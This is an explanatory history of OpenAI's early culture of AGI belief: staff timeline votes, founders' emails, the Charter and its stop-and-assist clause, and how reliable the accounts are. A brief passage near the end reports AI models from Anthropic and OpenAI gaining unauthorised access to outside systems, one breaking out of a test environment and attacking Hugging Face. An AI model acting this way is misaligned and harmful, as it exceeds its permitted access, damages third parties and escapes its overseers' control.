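# Belief in AGI and mission rituals in OpenAI's early research culture

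## OpenAI, AGI and where the accounts come from

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders wanted to help create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, and to see that everyone gained from it. Many of its early researchers expected AGI within their working lives, at a time when most of their field doubted it. They expressed this belief in a charter, a slogan, staff votes on when AGI would arrive, and some staged ceremonies. "Ritual" here means a group act that expressed the belief, such as a chant or ceremony, and is not a judgment about whether the belief was silly.

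### An odd goal for 2015

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity, without needing to earn a return. It would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later count the nonprofit raised far less, with under $45 million from its co-chair Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and more than $90 million from other donors. In OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025), co-founder Sam Altman remembers the start of work in January 2016 as "15 nerds sitting around trying to figure out how to make progress".

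In its founding statement, OpenAI wrote of "human-level AI" rather than AGI, called its arrival hard to predict, and hoped to have a leading research institution in place when it came. The founders were bolder in private. In June 2015, Altman had written to Musk that the mission would be "to create the first general AI".

Researchers had reasons to be wary of talk of AGI. According to OpenAI's founding statement, people once thought that solving chess would lead to human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves, useful for little else. Deep learning, in which a program learns a task from data instead of following hand-written rules, had recently produced excellent results in recognising images and speech and in translating text, but each of these was still a separate, narrow skill. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, says in Stratechery's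 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that when he asked his Harvard professors about AI research, they showed him hand-coded language software, which he was sure would never become AGI.

Altman told an interviewer that in OpenAI's early days "AGI sounded crazy" and was "kind of a pipe dream", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He has also said that an eminent scientist at an industrial laboratory privately messaged reporters to disparage OpenAI. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had the same ambition and seemed to Altman impossibly far ahead.

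These are founders' recollections, and founders whose bet paid off have good reason to exaggerate how unlikely success seemed. But Karen Hao's reporting gives their accounts some outside support. More than four years after OpenAI's founding, her article *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020) described a field still debating whether human-like autonomous systems were possible at all.

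### AGI, superintelligence, alignment

OpenAI settled on a definition of AGI in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most paid work better than people do and needs little supervision, whether or not it is conscious or understands anything the way a person does.

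The 2015 statement had imagined AI reaching "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which covers a wider range of tasks than the Charter's definition but only requires AI to match people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and sets no threshold. Lopatto and Field, covering a 2026 trial, reported that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, its main investor, defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter.

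Staff used the term AGI even more loosely. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls a joke from the early days that every employee would define it differently. This makes it hard to establish what people believed. Two researchers who both expected AGI within 15 years may have had quite different machines in mind, and there may be no clear way to tell afterwards which of them was right.

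Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, including the best experts. A system could pass the Charter's test for AGI by being only somewhat better than ordinary workers at most jobs.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. OpenAI (2019) listed "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" among its worries about AGI. In such cases, the designers specify a goal that isn't quite what they want, and the machine pursues it competently. OpenAI also listed malicious people subverting working systems and an economy that grows without improving anyone's life, neither of which better alignment would fix by itself. It nonetheless described its safety group's job as keeping systems "aligned with human values", which is more demanding than following the makers' intentions, because those intentions might be bad.

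### The people and the company's forms

Five people recur.

- Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, when he co-founded OpenAI. He was its chief executive by March 2019 and still is, apart from a few days in November 2023.
- Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer and ran a reading group on the long-term future of AI. He is OpenAI's president.
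- Ilya Sutskever, already a leading machine-learning researcher in 2015, was OpenAI's first research director and later its chief scientist. He has since left.
- Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic, a rival company that he runs.
- Jan Leike ran alignment research and, with Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. He resigned in May 2024.

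OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, and its business changed more abruptly in between.

- December 2015: a nonprofit, with no shareholders to repay.
- March 2019: a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing. Investors and staff could now earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times the stake for the first investors, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.
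- November 2022: ChatGPT, which Fortune dates to the 30th of the month. The legal form stayed the same. But in 2019 the company had said it was working exclusively on new technology and not on commercial products, and that was now plainly over.
- October 2025: the recapitalisation. As OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law consider its stated mission as well as profit. All its owners now hold ordinary shares, without the old cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% and appoints the board, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and staff and other investors have the rest.

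### One reporter and her sources

Most stories about rituals at OpenAI reached the public through one journalist, Karen Hao, and most of her sources for them are anonymous. Hao spent three days in the company's office in August 2019 and did nearly three dozen interviews for her 2020 profile in *MIT Technology Review*. Her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, draws on many more interviews. She spoke to 250 people for it, about 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees and executives, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a small website.

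Ninety people is a lot for a company that had around 100 staff in early 2019, so wholesale invention is very unlikely, but the number is weaker evidence for any particular scene. When a book relies on unnamed people to describe a party or a speech, readers can't tell how many witnesses support the account, how close they stood, or whether they had fallen out with the person they describe. Later retellings add no witnesses, as when Intelligibberish repeats one of the book's more startling Sutskever quotations.

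Hao also has her own view of the pursuit of AGI, which she calls "a faith-based idea" and "quasi-religious" in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. A reporter who thinks this will notice a chant or a bonfire, and may give it more space than a reporter who sees AGI as an ordinary engineering target. But Hao says the quasi-religious movements around AGI surprised her most in her reporting, which suggests that she did not start out looking for them. She is also more careful about Altman than a hostile writer might be, saying it is really hard to tell whether he himself believes or has simply found other people's belief useful.

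After the 2020 profile appeared, Altman told staff in an email that Hao later reported that its criticism was fair and that the leak was the most serious issue. He was writing to people who knew the facts, so his concession is decent evidence that the profile was broadly sound, though not that every anecdote in it was accurate. His concern about the leak also helps explain why employees who talked to reporters would want to stay anonymous.

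### Papers, testimony and memory

Readers can sometimes check Hao's account against other sources. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, also from 2025, is a biography of Altman, so it covers office culture mainly where that relates to his career. Former employees have also published posts. These have the advantage over anonymous quotations of being signed and first-hand, but each covers one person's years on one team, and people who write publicly about leaving a company are not a random sample of its staff.

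In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the investigation draws on memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Notes written at the time are more reliable than memory because they aren't shaped by hindsight, but these documents also come close to being a case against Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz as describing "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The memos and notes are therefore strong evidence of what two senior people had come to think of Altman, but much weaker evidence of how everyone else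 at the company felt about AGI.

The lawsuit Musk v. Altman produced the largest body of sworn testimony and private papers. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped pay for. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

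The trial's exhibits are more useful than its verdict. There were hundreds, including emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But the judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, and testimony kept returning to the management styles and honesty of Musk and Altman, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. The trial therefore provides much more evidence about money and control than about what ordinary researchers believed or chanted.

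Lawyers also choose what to show. Musk's lawyers showed entries from Brockman's private journal of August 2017, in which he weighed a for-profit path against a nonprofit one, to suggest that Brockman wanted to get rich. OpenAI was selective too. In a dated timeline with emails attached, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had "demanded majority equity" in a planned for-profit in autumn 2017. Local News Matters, reporting from the trial, adds that Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%. The two accounts can both be true, but someone who read only the timeline would get a rather different idea of the negotiation.

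Even OpenAI's official texts can differ between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding statement on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely". Somebody may have edited the page later, or two versions may have gone out in 2015. The difference is small, but it matters to a history of the company's attitude to safety.

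Accounts also differ between people who stayed and people who left. In the anniversary essay, Altman looks at old photographs and is struck by how happy and "unreasonably optimistic" everyone looks, and he calls the period "a crazy fun time". Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the "mission is invariant" despite all the changes in corporate structure. Amodei, who left, wrote in private notes quoted by Tech Brew that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". All three have a stake in how OpenAI's history is told. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion and reports that both it and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public.

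Money may not be the whole explanation. Someone who later quit in alarm may remember a chant at a party as a warning sign, and someone who stayed may remember it as a good joke, without either lying. They are more likely to agree on whether the chant happened than on how seriously people took it.

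## What early staff believed about AGI

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Hao, who reported the vote in February 2020, wrote that staff mostly saw it as a fun way to bond and that their estimates differed widely. But half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years.

Half of OpenAI's staff expected AGI by roughly early 2035, fifteen years from early 2020, and the rest expected it later or not at all. OpenAI had around 100 people in early 2019 and was still growing, so each half was fifty people or somewhat more, if everyone voted in the poll.

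A median doesn't measure how confident anyone was, and people may guess more freely in a bonding exercise than they would with money at stake. But the vote is still useful because it includes the rest of the staff, while most of the other evidence about AGI timelines at early OpenAI comes from the founders, who had donors and recruits to persuade.

### How far from the rest of the field

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two of the field's main conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was by various dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

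Their definition was much stricter than OpenAI's. It required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while OpenAI's covered only most economically valuable work. Machines that did nearly all office work but no plumbing might well meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet theirs.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, came closer in both timing and wording. They ran most of their survey in September and October 2019, weeks after Hao visited OpenAI's office, and got usable forecasts from 296 researchers. They asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, 25 years later than the OpenAI median.

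Some of that gap comes from differences between the questions. "More than 90%" is a higher bar than "most", the word that *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* also uses in defining AGI for Congress in 2018. Zhang and colleagues also asked their question in two forms. They asked some people how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of such machines, and asked others how likely the machines were in 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group gave timelines 57% shorter. A vote on when AGI will arrive looks more like the first form. If the two groups were about equal in size, the first group's answer would have been very roughly the mid-2040s, which closes more than half of the gap.

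Wording made an even bigger difference in 2016, so these figures are only rough estimates. Grace and colleagues asked a subset of their respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable and got 122 years instead of 45, even though the two questions are logically much the same.

Half of OpenAI expected AGI to exist by 2035. In August 2020, Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, gave that a 10% chance in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020). He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2045, five years sooner than he had estimated in 2015. He defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

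| Forecast | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff vote, reported February 2020 | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (the Charter's definition) | About 2035 (median guess) |
| Irpan, August 2020 | Match or exceed humans at 95% or more of such work | 2045 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | Beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
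| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, other wording | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2138 |

OpenAI's staff expected AGI sooner than their field did, though probably by less than 25 years. The field also treated AGI as possible. The 2016 respondents collectively gave a very demanding version of AGI a 10% chance by 2025, and someone who was 30 in 2019 will be 71 in 2060.

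Selection could explain much of the remaining difference. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that exists to build it, and some gave up a lot of money to do so. According to a list of salaries Brockman emailed to Musk in February 2016, founding staff received $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Talented colleagues and the freedom to publish also attracted staff, so belief in AGI doesn't fully explain why they accepted less pay.

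### Bigger networks and faster computers

In a February 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He did not think computing power was the main obstacle, though he said computers might also be too slow and there was no way to tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having but mattered less than talented people.

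By June 2017 Sutskever's emphasis had changed. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. He told Musk that universities had been able to compete with Google when a big cluster only let a laboratory run more experiments at once. Now, he said, engineers could join hundreds of chips to run a single experiment a hundred times larger. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

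A month later he turned this into a forecast. His email of 12 July 2017 argues roughly as follows:

- Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples, are among the oldest ideas in AI. They were right all along and only needed modern hardware.
- Breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose the thread when experiments run longer. What the hardware can do in that time therefore limits what they can discover.
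- Hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. That compounds to between 10,000 and 100,000 times.
- In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take two to four years more.

AGI could have come between 2023 and 2025 on this schedule. Sutskever thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI then had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks.

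Tenfold growth had some basis in recent trends. In the abstract for a 2018 talk, published by the conference organiser O'Reilly, Brockman noted that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. But Sutskever was predicting faster hardware, and some of this growth presumably came from companies buying more chips, which they can't keep doing at that rate for long.

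The last step looks weakest. Sutskever admitted several key ideas were still missing, including how a system could use what it knew about one thing to learn another, and how to adapt to situations unlike those in its training. He expected researchers to find these ideas once they had fast enough machines, just as he thought physicists would quickly work out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator. Past successes only partly support this, because they leave out the ideas nobody found.

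Brockman made a similar case in public on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, arguing that people had drawn the wrong lesson from AI's two long slumps. The Perceptron, an early neural network, attracted wild press claims in the late 1950s, and critics spent the next decade discrediting it. Larger computers brought neural networks back in the 1980s, he said, but the networks had around 20 artificial neurons and could learn very little. In 2012 the same simple approach started to beat decades of specialised work. It solved many kinds of problem with a few tools, and it improved with larger networks, more data and more computing. Brockman still didn't think scaling up existing systems would be enough. "There are missing ideas," he said, naming reasoning as one gap.

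The belief in scale soon affected the company's plans. In early 2017, according to OpenAI (2024), the founders began calculating how much computing an AGI might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. That was far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, so they started looking for a structure that could take investors' money.

### What the founders told each other

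In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The founders' emails show that by November, before the laboratory had opened, he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He was reporting on fundraising, so the email is evidence of what he could persuade others to believe as well as what he believed himself.

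The same caution applies to most of these emails. Musk was a major donor who had asked the founders to instil "a high sense of urgency", and bold forecasts were likely to please him.

On 20 September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman emailed him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". This email is harder to explain as salesmanship, because they knew they might lose him. He replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. Founders can resist a domineering partner for ordinary reasons, but they wrote as though somebody would soon control AGI.

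They were two of the firmest believers in AGI at OpenAI, but they also thought that, for some weeks at least, they hadn't been acting on that belief. Planning for success had seemed so hubristic, they admitted, that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe that they will build AGI.

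Early staff avoided predicting a date for AGI in public. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that it was reasonable to start taking AGI seriously but hard to know how far away it was. Sutskever added that he had come to think it might arrive "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". Brockman went a little further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying AGI would come "certainly within our lifetimes" and possibly much sooner than people expected.

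In private, Sutskever gave 2023 to 2025 as an optimistic case for AGI, and Brockman gave 2028 in a pitch. Neither estimate is directly comparable with the staff's median of 2035, but together they suggest that the typical employee expected AGI later than the founders did.

### A vow and a wedding

Brockman told Stratechery that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence struck him when he was first learning to program. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, since nobody could write down all the rules. By 2015 Brockman thought that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best thing he could do with his career. He wrote in a note, reported in Hao's profile, that he would help bring about AGI even as a janitor.

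In 2019 Greg Brockman held his civil wedding in OpenAI's office. Ilya Sutskever officiated, and a robotic hand carried the rings. OpenAI's researchers had been trying since at least 2017 to teach this kind of hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

There is little reason to doubt that the wedding happened, since it had named participants and took place in an office full of colleagues. Its connection to AGI is less clear. Brockman had co-founded the company, and plenty of people would ask a close colleague to officiate and include a robot as a joke. The janitor note is more direct evidence of belief, although the story also flatters a founder. Neither is much evidence of what the rest of the staff believed.

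### Doubters outside and inside

Many serious researchers thought the premise was wrong. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), the interviewer asked Brockman about researchers who believed that AI would have to move past deep learning to reach human level. Brockman said the framing "isn't quite right", because progress depends on data, computing and algorithms together. The same year, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent figures in AI when AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen gave a year, and the average was 2099.

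Skeptics had reason to doubt AGI because AI researchers had twice promised far more than they delivered. Brockman himself said that this had made talk of AGI almost taboo.

The founders' short-term predictions also gave sceptics grounds for doubt. In June 2017 Sutskever said that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version of Dota 2 within a month. The program beat the world's best players in August, only slightly later than he predicted. He also said that the robotic hand would manage a Rubik's Cube or one of two similar tricks within six months, but in December 2018 Altman was still promising Musk those demonstrations for the next quarter. In July 2017 Sutskever expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system, by the end of August, but researchers were still working on the problem years later.

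Up to half of OpenAI's own staff expected AGI after 2035 or never. They didn't need to agree on a date to share the mission. Someone who put the chance of AGI within 15 years at 10%, as Irpan did, could still think it the most important thing to work on, and Brockman openly called the timeline uncertain.

### The forecasts from late 2026

Sutskever made his most checkable predictions in July 2017, when he wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. He was badly wrong about the timing but much less wrong about what AI would learn to do. By July 2020, robotics was nowhere near solved and people still won the competitions. ChatGPT came more than two years later, and AI has since proved theorems that had been open for decades.

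AI researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected AI to be able to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

It is too early to judge the 2019 OpenAI staff's median date of 2035, which is more than eight years away, but outside opinion has moved towards it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, compares two surveys that asked AI researchers about human-level machines. The median date fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, closing about half of the gap with OpenAI's staff. The 2023 survey predates three years of rapid progress.

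The vote may be hard to score even in 2035. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that OpenAI had first pictured AGI as a point in time that everyone would agree on, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

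## The Charter and how staff were held to it

OpenAI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but from April 2018 they all worked under the Charter, a short document about what to do as AGI came closer. OpenAI wrote that it had refined the strategy in the Charter over two years, with comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. It called the timeline to AGI uncertain and made no forecast.

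The Charter begins with the mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build a safe AGI itself, but it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. The Charter then sets out four principles.

### The four principles

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gets over AGI for everyone's good, and not to enable uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of your own, which company directors normally owe to the company and its shareholders. The Charter mentions employees only in this principle, where OpenAI says it expects to need a lot of money and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and other stakeholders. An employee who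 took this principle seriously would object to a profitable deal that gave one government or firm too much power, and would accept limits on their outside investments.

The "long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting the rest of the field to adopt it. It also contains the stop-and-assist clause. If OpenAI ever acted on that clause, researchers might have to hand years of their own work to a competitor.

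"Technical leadership" means staying at the cutting edge of AI. OpenAI argues that it can't influence AGI's effect on society through policy work and safety advocacy alone. So an engineer who makes models more powerful serves the mission, and a colleague who thinks OpenAI should only study safety disagrees with the Charter.

The last principle, "cooperative orientation", commits OpenAI to working with other institutions and providing public goods, which in 2018 meant publishing most of its research. But OpenAI expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, so researchers had to accept that some of their papers might never be released.

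OpenAI did not rank these principles. Staff had to try to be first and also be willing to stop competing, and the Charter has no procedure for an employee who thinks managers have got that balance wrong.

### Pay and contracts

The best-known evidence that OpenAI held its staff to the Charter is Hao's 2020 profile. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Hao called the Charter "so sacred" that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed it, and wrote that Brockman recited it "like scripture".

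The pay rule is probably real. Staff would have known if it wasn't, and Altman told them afterwards that the profile's criticism was fair. The comparison with scripture is Hao's own, and a founder can memorise his organisation's principles without considering them sacred. Inverse also compared the Charter to a sacred text, but it was summarising the same profile, so its comparison isn't independent evidence.

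The Next Web does not report what the pay criteria were or how much money depended on them, and the rule's effect on staff would depend heavily on both. A manager might check that an employee knew the Charter, that their projects were consistent with it, or that they seemed to believe in it. Checking projects would be a fairly ordinary performance standard. If pay depended on belief, employees could lose money by voicing doubts.

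The Charter is also so general that almost any project at OpenAI would fit it. Work on more powerful models counts as technical leadership, and work on controlling them counts as long-term safety. Unless the criteria were much more specific than the Charter itself, the rule probably did more to reward staff for sounding committed than to restrict what they did.

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it announced that the company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold stakes in the company. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where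 investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

As OpenAI describes them, these agreements mainly protected the company from its own investors and staff. Anyone who had signed would find it hard to complain if the board gave up profits for the mission. But signing did not obviously help employees who thought OpenAI was giving up the mission for profits. They had to rely on the nonprofit's board to agree and act.

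### How leaders and critics used it

The Charter came eleven months before OpenAI became a capped-profit company. Inverse dates it to the switch, which makes it look as if it was written to reassure people about the money. But the founders had concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, so they already had investors in mind when they wrote that OpenAI would have to "marshal substantial resources".

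OpenAI has since used the Charter to defend both changes to its legal form. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General, who supervises charities in the state, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the Charter's line about needing to be on the cutting edge to support the founders' old argument that donations could not pay for enough computing. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years before. OpenAI argues that without investors, companies with no commitment to safe AI would overtake it and the mission would fail.

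The point about cost is hard to dispute, but the claim about being overtaken is less secure. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that got ahead, so it did not think being overtaken was always bad. The argument for raising money therefore works only if the likely winners are not careful rivals. OpenAI's examples of competitors without a charitable commitment were xAI, Meta and Google.

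Leaders could also cite the Charter's sentence about publishing less as a reason, announced in advance, to keep research private. Within a year of the Charter, OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. Hao also saw less principled motives, and The Next Web quotes her description of a company obsessed with secrecy, its image and keeping employees loyal.

Former staff have used the Charter against the company. In April 2025 twelve of them, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was then planning to move control of the business from the nonprofit to a new public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they argued that nonprofit control made the Charter believable, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who worried about safety.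 Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it. They said that under the new plan OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a safer rival, because shareholders would want it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further and declared that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people while leaving its growth unchecked (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he also had a large part of his savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose money if Musk won, so self-interest doesn't easily explain the accusation. He had concluded that Altman lied to staff about agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and inferred that Altman was probably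 insincere about the Charter too. That is a good reason for suspicion, but not direct evidence of why OpenAI wrote the Charter or what the people who wrote it believed in 2018.

The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. A month later, OpenAI quoted the brief in its letter to the Attorney General. The former employees had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", and OpenAI used their praise to support its own account of that restructuring. By then OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan they objected to most and said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

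### Does the stop-and-assist clause already apply?

The former employees chose the stop-and-assist clause as an example because it is the most specific promise in the Charter, and the one that would cost OpenAI most. It has three conditions:

- Another project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
- That project comes close to building AGI. OpenAI says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.
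- It does so "before we do".

If all three hold, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with the project and start assisting it, with details to be agreed case by case. It explained in the Charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race, without time for adequate safety precautions. In 2019 it added that it was willing to merge with the organisation behind such a project even if its own investors got nothing.

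Anthropic best fits the condition about values and safety, arguably. Its head, Amodei, once led OpenAI's safety work, and several of OpenAI's safety researchers have moved there. Its legal form is no obstacle either. In its reply to the twelve former employees, OpenAI defended its own plan by pointing out that Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after testers accidentally left them connected to the outside world. But OpenAI could hardly disqualify a rival for this, because its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, considers that attack arguably the most serious of these incidents.

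The other large American laboratories have weaker claims under the clause. In 2025, OpenAI said that Google, Meta and xAI had no charitable commitment to AGI that benefits everyone. The clause refers only to values and safety, so it would be strange to require charitable status, and Google DeepMind has had safety researchers for as long as OpenAI has existed. Still, OpenAI decides who is value-aligned, and it has more or less said that these three are not. It also told the Attorney General that xAI's owner, Musk, was running a campaign of harassment against it.

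Closeness to AGI is harder to judge because it requires a forecast. For a test made in December 2026, the two years end in December 2028. The simplest argument that Anthropic meets this condition starts from OpenAI's own claims. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind make models about as good as OpenAI's. If OpenAI is only months away, the other two probably have at least an even chance of getting there within two years. So someone who believes Altman's forecast and considers Anthropic a responsible company should conclude that OpenAI ought to be talking to Anthropic about stopping the race.

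Altman may be using the term AGI loosely, as OpenAI's staff often did, and not in the Charter's sense, so his forecast alone isn't enough to settle the matter. But this only helps OpenAI if AGI in the Charter's sense would arrive more than about two years after AGI in the looser sense. It would also be awkward for a company to tell the public that AGI is almost here and then argue, when its own promise comes up, that AGI is still distant.

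OpenAI could also say that it is ahead. The words "before we do" have two possible meanings. They could mean that a rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, in which case the clause applies only when OpenAI has fallen behind, and a company that believes it is leading or level has no obligation. Or they could mean that a rival gets close before OpenAI has actually built AGI, in which case a tie is enough. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's reason for making the promise, because two laboratories that are level are in the kind of race it was worried about, whereas a laboratory that is far behind does little for safety by dropping out. However, the first reading is closer to how people normally talk about coming second, and the text doesn't rule it out.

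The number of competitors is a more serious problem. OpenAI seems to have written the clause with one leading project in mind. If it stopped competing with Anthropic today, both would still be racing against Google, Meta, xAI and others. A combined laboratory might have a bigger lead and could use some of it to work on safety, but it might also concentrate power, which OpenAI promised to avoid in another principle. Anthropic would also have to agree, and regulators might object to two of the largest AI companies deciding not to compete.

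These objections make it doubtful that a full merger would be wise, but they don't show that the conditions are unmet. With Anthropic as the rival, there is a good case that they are met if you take Altman at his word and read "before we do" in light of the clause's purpose. The case is much weaker if you think AGI in the Charter's sense is unlikely before 2029. Either way, outsiders can't easily show that OpenAI has broken the promise, because OpenAI judges the rival's values and its chance of success, and the Charter describes the two-year trigger only as what "might be" typical.

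The promise now has some legal backing. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring needed the consent of the Attorneys General of California and Delaware, and Not For Private Gain reports that their agreements require the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. On safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Charter lists the promise to stop and assist a rival under "long-term safety," which suggests that keeping it is a safety decision. If so, directors could not legitimately refuse because of lost profits. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. And in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so nearly all the people who would enforce the promise would also have to carry it out.

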